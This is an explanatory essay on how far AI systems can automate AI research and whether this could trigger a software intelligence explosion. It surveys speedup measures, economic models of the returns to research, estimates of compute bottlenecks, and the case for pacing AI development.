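# How far AI can automate and speed up AI research, and what the answer means for pacing AI development

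## What the disagreement is about

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers: coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. It can be partial or full, and partial automation is already routine. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true a year earlier, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. Experts disagree about whether automated research could dramatically accelerate AI progress in the coming decade, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Some of the disagreement is about facts that only the companies know, and much of it arises because people use the word "speedup" to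 mean several different things.

### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers produce one by running a learning procedure over a huge body of data on large clusters of chips, which can take three months or more. Progress from one model to the next comes from computing power, data and research work, according to *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026), a primer by a writer who wants governments to consider slowing the field.

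Computing power, or compute, depends mostly on money and chip supply. Training data used to consist of text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. In mathematics and coding, developers now also have a model attempt problems and train it on whether its attempts succeed.

Research is the search for better ways of using the other two. Many of its results are compute multipliers, advances that give the same capability for less training compute. A training method that matches last year's model with half the compute is a multiplier of two, and a second such advance reduces the compute needed to a quarter. A company's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by all the multipliers it has accumulated. A company with three times the chips and a combined multiplier of four has twelve times the effective compute it started with.

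Finding a multiplier also takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas, usually on models much smaller than the one they finally plan to train. The computing power used in these tests is called experiment compute. It is separate from the compute for the final training run, though both may come from the same data centre.

Showing that models are improving faster requires a measure that stays useful for years. Single benchmarks (standard tests) stop being useful once models approach the top score. On SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, models went from low single digits to near the top score in two years. Analysts therefore use a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to compare models of different dates. Another common measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, judged by how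 long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a time horizon of about four minutes for the company's best model of March 2024 and twelve hours for one released two years later.

### What researchers do, and what AI does for them

Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering is writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

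*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives a finer breakdown. It lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, modeled on O\*NET, the database economists use to split American jobs into tasks. One category covers operations, which includes watching a training run for signs of trouble and restoring it when it goes wrong, keeping thousands of chips working and in use, and keeping the public-facing service online. The institute's researchers rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) through 3 (AI does large chunks under close human direction) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). They call the ratings quite subjective.

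Coding has changed most. By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. AI also handles experiments well when somebody else has fixed the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 the average result was about a threefold gain; by April 2026 it was about 52-fold, where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (The company warns against reading this as a gain in real training speed, since the size of the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code has.)

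OpenAI describes AI systems with much the same abilities and limits. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). People at both companies still choose the problems and decide which results to believe, an ability researchers often call "taste".

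### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Claims about AI speeding up AI research usually concern one of these:

- The share of tasks automated is the fraction of research work that AI systems do.
- Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work, without AI, to produce what they now produce with it.
- The speed of software progress is how quickly compute multipliers accumulate.
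- The progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve overall, compared with a stated earlier period.

The claim that "AI writes most of the code" covers only one kind of task and does not even establish AI's share of research work as a whole. According to Anthropic's own measurements, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, months after they had begun writing more than 80% of its code.

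It also doesn't settle labour uplift. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half reading, planning and arguing about results. If AI made the coding instantaneous and the researcher kept the same mix of work, output would only double, because the other half would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once there was much more code to review.

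The mix of inputs can change. When code is easy to produce, people will use more of it and may need less of something else. How far that works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, contrasts left and right shoes, where extra units of one are useless without the other, with butter and margarine, where either will do. The same question arises one level up, where the inputs are research labour and experiment compute.

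People also disagree about how much the extra code is worth. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that even with AI writing 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce large amounts of very low-value code. One reader objected that this would require code quality to have fallen a lot, when good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of what they commit. Kwa's examples from METR suggest that volume can grow without anyone lowering standards, because people use AI to write code that nobody would have written by hand, such as a visualiser for the dependencies between a project's tasks, or a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, and Kwa, after allowing for such effects, put the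 uplift at around 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the modelling.

Labour uplift is itself hard to measure. METR (2026) distinguishes the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it, the time it saves on the tasks they choose now that they have it, and the increase in the value of what they produce. These can differ widely. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors at Anthropic, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The time saving is enormous, but no one was going to spend four years on those fixes, so the gain in value, which labour uplift is supposed to capture, is presumably much smaller. Similarly, OpenAI says its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do, as reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), but that amount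 of work does not show how much sooner the results arrive.

Even an exact figure for the labour uplift would overstate the speedup in software progress, because faster researchers share the same experiment compute. Overall progress would speed up by even less, because the supply of training chips does not speed up with the research. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's training compute doubles twice in a year and its researchers' software improvements are worth another two doublings, so that effective compute doubles four times. For overall progress to go twice as fast, effective compute must double eight times in a year. If chips still supply two of those doublings, software must supply six instead of two, which means software progress must triple.

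Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applied this kind of reasoning to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found capabilities there improving about twice as fast as a year before. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated that for AI to have caused the doubling, software progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times faster and labour uplift around 10. She pictures that uplift as a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. This would speed up research more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done per hour. Kwa, who weights labour and compute differently, thinks an uplift of about 3.5 would be enough to double the overall pace. People who agree on every definition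 can therefore still differ by a factor of nearly three on how much labour uplift a doubling requires.

Faster progress in capabilities also doesn't show that AI is speeding up research, because capabilities can improve faster without any help from AI labour if companies buy more chips. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI companies' revenue has been growing faster each year, which gives them more money for compute.

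### From Good's argument to the present one

Irving John Good, a British mathematician, described how machines might improve machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), long before any system could do it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

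The argument describes a feedback loop but doesn't establish how fast it would run. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, in which case the loop could keep slowing down. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky framed the question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence comes from using each gain to produce the next.

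People now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. Full recursive self-improvement means the loop no longer needs people. People use the term loosely, which causes arguments that are only about what it means. Anthropic reserves it for a system that autonomously designs its own successor, and writes that "we are not there yet". Linch applies it to any AI that speeds up the development of later AI, and so concludes that it is already in its early-to-middle stages.

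An old objection to Good's argument was that better machines need better chips, and chip factories take years to build. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates and sustains itself through better software alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Most of the present dispute is about this version.

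### Four questions

Researchers disagree about how much of AI research AI can do. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research jobs are harder to automate than they look, because most of a researcher's tasks require more than reasoning, such as acting independently, handling information other than text, and keeping a long piece of work coherent. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it happens on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies that would automate it know the work firsthand.

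Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that how much a given degree of automation speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining bottlenecks limit progress. Someone can accept that AI will soon do nine-tenths of the work and still expect the last tenth, or a shortage of compute for experiments, to determine how fast research advances.

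Whether the speedup then compounds or fades depends partly on what economists call the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency then lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above one, the extra effort more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress accelerates. If r is below one, it doesn't, and progress slows. Chan and colleagues add other sources of friction to this simple case, including limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months however clever the researchers are.

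People also disagree about timing, but a date means little unless it is clear what event it refers to. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. This is a forecast about how much work AI can do, and it leaves open how the pace of progress will change afterwards. One person might expect full automation within two years, followed by a short burst of progress that soon fades. Another might expect full automation to take decades and then lead to an explosion of progress. Both would say no if asked only whether AI will "take off soon".

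### Pacing

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities improve, without halting them. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down in this sense. One way to do this is a waiting period after training, also called a deployment lag, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones.

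If automation makes AI improve several times faster and each gain brings the next one sooner, governments could have months rather than years to test new models and write rules for them. Any limit on AI development would then need to be in place before the acceleration began. If the gains are small or soon fade, the same limit would hold back useful technology and improve safety much less.

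## Economic models of AI improving AI

Economists usually model innovation as a kind of production, with research effort as the input and better technology as the output. Charles Jones published the standard version in 1995 to describe whole economies. Formal work on a software intelligence explosion mostly adapts his equations, treating AI software as the technology and assuming that AI systems eventually take over from human researchers. The adapted equations give a clear condition under which progress would keep accelerating by itself. The data for checking this condition are poor, and some published estimates meet it while others do not.

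### The feedback loop, step by step

Eth and Davidson start from a toy case. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the work required for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows down if it grows by more, because the workforce doubles each time.

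The general version needs one equation. Let S be software efficiency and R cumulative research effort, both starting at 1. Then

S = R^r

where r is the returns to research, the number of doublings of S for each doubling of R. To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. Once AI systems do all the research, effort per month grows in proportion to S, as in the toy case. Each doubling then involves 2^(1/r) times the work, shared among twice the workforce, so it takes

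2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is exactly one, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is above one the doublings get shorter, and if it is below one they get longer. (In calculus: if dR/dt = kS, the growth rate of S is rk·S^(1 − 1/r), which rises with S only when r is above one.)

Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. With r = 1.4, each doubling takes about 0.82 times as long as the last, so the next three take 4.9, 4.0 and 3.3 months. In the idealised model, infinitely many doublings take a total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 33 months. The tenth doubling, which completes a thousandfold gain, ends at about month 29, and the twentieth takes about four days.

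With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last: 6 months, then 8.1, then 10.9. Progress slows but never stops, and by month 33 the software is about twelve times as efficient as at the start. Eth and Davidson stress that a slowing loop can be fast for a while. If software efficiency were already doubling every month when AI took over all the research, an r of 0.7 would still give a roughly 30-fold gain in a bit under a year. They very roughly equate that with the current yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

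Progress could conceivably start that fast because full automation would expand the research workforce in a single jump, before the loop began to compound. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test of AI research ability, models used around half a million tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate the chips could do the work of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level AI needs no more computation than today's systems. It may well need more at first. Eth and Davidson note that early systems might take thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people.

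The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Jones's fuller equation is dS/dt = S^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the research effort at a given moment, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much progress increases when more researchers work in parallel. Here r = λ/β. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of published estimates, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. If r held steady and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. Their λ is surprisingly high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, even though people working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. With λ set to 1 and the same r, reaching that speed would take about 23 months.

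### Where the runaway would stop

Real software could not become infinitely good by month 33, as it does in the r = 1.4 example, because a fixed set of chips can only do so much. At that physical limit, further research doesn't help, so r is zero. This means r must fall below one at some point before software reaches the limit, and progress slows after that.

The equations would probably fail well before that. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that Jones built his model for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas in an explosion they would grow by orders of magnitude. The model also puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Taken literally, it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, they would have to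 wait for their experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come after others.

In practice, the important question is how many doublings happen before r drops below one. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to be just above the level of the first systems that can automate AI research. Humans are presumably only the first species clever enough to do science, and AI systems will probably train on far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that learning could become much more efficient. This is a decent argument that the limit is far off, but it gives little indication of how quickly r would fall along the way.

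### Estimates of r

AI systems do not yet do all of AI research, so every estimate of r comes from years when people did it. To estimate r, authors divide the number of times software efficiency doubled over some period by the number of times cumulative research effort doubled. Efficiency usually means how little computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score. Effort is harder to observe, and most authors count researchers or papers.

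Much of the early evidence came from Epoch AI, where in 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of estimating idea production. Eth and Davidson draw on Epoch's results for several fields and consider image recognition the most relevant to frontier AI. Ho and Whitfill later applied the paper-counting method to language models.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a shortcut to estimate r. When software progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They estimate that efficiency and research inputs (leading companies' staff and experiment chips) each grow about threefold a year, so r is about one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same ratio but measures efficiency mainly by the computing power needed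 to run a model, because this determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support.

| Evidence | Reported by | Central estimate of r | Range (90% or 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tadepalli | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Inputs at leading AI companies | Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | none given |
| Efficiency of running models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Linear programming | Eth and Davidson | 1.1 | none given |
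| Computer vision, by paper counts | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Image recognition, by researcher numbers | Eth and Davidson | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Language models, by paper counts | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Eth and Davidson | 3.5 | none given |

Eth and Davidson adjust these figures by judgement. Training efficiency leaves out both improvements made after training, such as better prompting and tools, and new abilities that can't be expressed as an amount of computing power. They think each omission might double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while the supply of chips was growing. The adjustments therefore affect the estimate about as much as the data do, and the final range still includes both outcomes.

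The measures of effort are also crude. Counting papers on language models misses ideas that came from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a design feature from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that this biases r downwards, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research. A fuller count would then show effort growing less for the same gain in efficiency. But when they replaced paper counts with OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget, their figures implied an r just under one.

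A more worrying problem is that software and computing power improved together. Tadepalli cites an analysis by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in language-model efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only about 2.6 from changes that help at any scale. If only the scale-independent part would continue on a fixed stock of chips, r would be around 0.1 and any acceleration would die out almost at once. Cunningham and colleagues offer a less drastic reading, in which researchers may have looked for methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips, and would look for other methods if the stock were fixed.

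Researchers also disagree about how much a fixed supply of experiment compute would lower r. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got different answers from two versions of the same model.

### Harder ideas and slow training runs

People who doubt that an explosion is possible often point out that ideas get harder to find. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers. AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

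The usual reply is that r already accounts for this. Semiconductors are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet Davidson estimated in earlier work that each doubling of cumulative research spending on computer hardware had halved the cost of computing about seven times (he and Eth think this may be somewhat too high). Better chips did not proportionally increase the supply of chip researchers, so there was no closed feedback loop of the kind that automated AI research would create. This answers the general objection, but not a narrower version that Eth and Davidson raise themselves. Each new generation of chips may have made new, easy discoveries possible by letting researchers work at a scale nobody had tried before. If the chips stayed fixed, ideas could get harder to find much faster than they have so far.

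Training time is a different obstacle, because adding researchers doesn't shorten a run that has already started. In the r = 1.4 example, the fifth doubling starts a year and a half into the acceleration and would have to finish in 2.7 months, but a frontier training run can take three months or more.

Eth and Davidson think the time needed for training runs would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Some improvements need no long training run, including better tools, better prompting and short bursts of extra training on an existing model. Developers can also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software research makes training 30 times more efficient, a two-month run could be cut to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. The present length of training runs is already a compromise, and developers would have good reason to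 choose shorter ones if models went out of date within weeks.

Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to improve the model. Eth and Davidson concede that keeping r above one might rule out ever-shorter runs, and that the methods which avoid long runs could fail to sustain progress. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how tightly training time would limit progress. The reply shows that developers could avoid the obstacle in principle, but not that they could do so for ten doublings in a row.

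### Partial automation

All of this assumes that AI systems do every research task. As long as people still do some of them, those tasks limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law).

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, works out how tight this limit is. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and people do the others. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research output can't exceed

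(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

times what the people would produce alone. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is zero if they go together like left and right shoes. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, which he takes from an Epoch AI model of automation and growth.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 6× |
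| 90% | 10× | 100× | about 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× | about 130,000× |

Tadepalli allows any value of σ between 0 and 0.83, so even if we knew that AI does 90% of the tasks, we would know very little about how much the remaining 10% would slow progress.

Research would approach these ceilings only with an enormous supply of AI labour, so he gives two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep raising the ceiling, and it has to become cheaper to run fast enough to supply the labour needed to approach it. If AI automates tasks rapidly without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Gains in efficiency alone produce a huge surplus of AI labour that has to wait for people to do the tasks AI can't.

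To estimate the speed of automation, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Based on the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software. On these figures, automation has a return of 3.45, well above the one it needs to meet its condition. Efficiency has a return of 1.07, which is barely enough to meet its own condition.

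When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns that this figure describes the spread of the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of cases. This finding looks more robust, but it assumes that task length is what makes research hard to automate. That assumption may not hold, because deciding which of two results to believe may take a researcher ten minutes and still be among the last tasks handed over to AI.

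Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how close today's partly automated research is to sustaining its own acceleration. For that to happen, the product of three quantities must be at least one: r, the extra research effort that comes from a more capable model, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient software. If r is one and each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, then each one-point improvement in the model must raise research effort by at least 15%.

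The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of roughly that period, the company's staff got little or no measurable benefit from AI, and by the end they reported that it made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point. A steady 15% would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only human labour, which is one part of research effort. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the gain per point appears to be rising.

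However, the conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency gains. They assume threefold yearly gains, but they also list a 2026 estimate by Ho that puts the gains from all kinds of software progress at tenfold. Substituting that figure alone roughly doubles r and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% is enough to pass it. Whitfill and Cunningham, in a July 2026 note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Chan and colleagues, citing the same work, think that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

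The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models. That revenue pays for more chips and data, which strengthens the feedback even if the software loop is too weak by itself.

Uneven automation could also produce temporary accelerations in progress, which Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the cost of that process to nothing, overall efficiency would only double. Gains are also limited when a process is already near its maximum efficiency. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, research can at most double the code's speed.

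Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and least with designing new kinds of model. AI could therefore improve very quickly at coding, mathematics and parts of its own development while its usefulness in most other work grew no faster than before.

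## Whether limited computing power caps the speedup

Most of the estimates of r measure research effort by the number of researchers. But AI research also needs experiments, which require chips. A company that automates its researchers gets much more labour but no more chips, so the new researchers could have to wait for computing time. Tadepalli leaves this possibility out of his model and says it could prevent an explosion even where his conditions hold.

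Automated researchers also run on chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The stock of chips is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates from November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But companies have to plan this growth far ahead. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about two years for a major upgrade of a chip factory and a lead time of four to five years for Hyperion, a very large data centre that Meta is building. A sudden surplus of AI researchers probably couldn't shorten these times much, so treating the stock of chips as fixed is a reasonable simplification for an acceleration that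 lasts months.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity formula

Y = (a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI) and Y is research output, which can represent the pace of software progress. The weight a measures how much compute matters at today's mix of inputs. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so a higher ρ means labour can replace compute more easily. At ρ = 0 the formula reduces to K^a × L^(1−a).

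Suppose K, L and Y all equal 1 today, a = 0.5, and K stays fixed. If ρ = −1, ten times the labour gives Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. As labour grows further, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so adding researchers can never more than double output.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
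| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | none |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | just under 2× | 2× |

There is a ceiling whenever ρ is negative, but for small increases in labour ρ hardly matters. With 1.6 times the labour, output rises by between 23% and 28% in every row. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an estimate of about this size for real companies: *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speedup in engineering at 1.6 times and the resulting speedup in overall AI progress at about 1.15 times. Gains this modest can't show which row describes AI research. (Cotra's pairing of a tenfold labour uplift with software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast would fit the row for ρ = −0.2, but she inferred the uplift rather than measuring it.)

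The ceiling depends strongly on the weight a. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what leading companies spend on research. Setting a to 2/3 instead of 0.5 lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 8.

A large weight on compute, a, can prevent an explosion even when there is no ceiling. At ρ = 0, if compute has a weight of two-thirds and stays fixed, doubling labour adds only a third as much, proportionally, as doubling both inputs. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r by three. Their estimate for language models drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the others also fall below one. Progress would then continue indefinitely but keep slowing down.

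Sceptics have often taken their values of ρ from other industries. Estimates for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI have used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum speedup of roughly sixfold. Whether AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect is an open question.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

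Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method assumes that companies try to get the most research for their money. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, such a company will use more compute per employee, and the shift will be larger if compute can easily replace people. This gives an equation they could fit to the data:

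log(compute per employee) = constant + elasticity × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

The result was an elasticity of 2.58. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, and there would be no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which the input that matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. They measured this as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other at all, such as left and right shoes.

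The two versions disagree because they assume that companies were buying different things. In both, wages were a shrinking share of research spending. One version assumes that companies were buying computation, which had become much cheaper relative to wages. Since they spent a growing share of their money on it even as its price fell, they were probably using it in place of researchers. The other version assumes that they were buying near-frontier experiments, which had become more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. Companies that spend a growing share on something as its price rises probably can't do without it.

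It isn't clear which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimated elasticity, and the change was huge.

For the second version, Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, so the data can't show how companies respond to a change in that number. They concede that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

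They also checked whether the results survived changes to the sample and the method. The second version stayed close to zero or below it. The first usually stayed well above one, but a different way of calculating the price of compute brought it down to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar, although an elasticity below one implies a ceiling. (With a = 0.5 the ceiling would be about 300 times today's pace, too high to matter for a long time.)

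Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive. They also cite an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. This puts the ratio of experiment to training compute at nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed one to three. A constant-factor error in this ratio wouldn't affect their two elasticity estimates, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over the years. METR listed experiments among several possible bottlenecks in a July 2026 note, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

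Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below one and experiment capacity stays fixed, a software intelligence explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If ideas did become easier to find in this way, human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson, who had worked with Eth on the case for a software intelligence explosion, replied to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both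 inputs to the formula double, so output doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the ceiling applies only if one input stays fixed.

A sceptic can use Whitfill and Wu's second version to respond that companies use efficiency gains to train more capable models, so the models worth experimenting on become more capable too. Better software then helps the experiments and the final training run equally, and the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

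Davidson answers that researchers might learn enough from experiments much smaller than the final run. Davidson also points out that over the past ten years training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably. Software progress didn't slow, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

Neither answer is decisive. Whitfill and Wu's model already allows for small experiments. If a run a thousandth the size of the final one is informative enough, a company can do a thousand times as many. This makes research faster at every point, but it doesn't change whether progress accelerates by itself. That would change only if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small runs. The rapid growth in the number of researchers over the same ten years weakens the historical argument,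 because it may have made up for having fewer large experiments.

AI labour could also improve the experiments. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested that it could choose more promising directions, design better tests, remove subtle bugs and stop experiments early. It could also focus on improvements that need no large experiments, such as better scaffolding, the software that lets a finished model use tools and work through long tasks. The researchers guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress 2 to 20 times faster, but emphasised how uncertain they were.

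Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and has doubts about anything below 30. This is largely why he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. But he bases these judgments on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, so his range for ρ mostly reflects an intuition about how much a huge supply of researchers could achieve.

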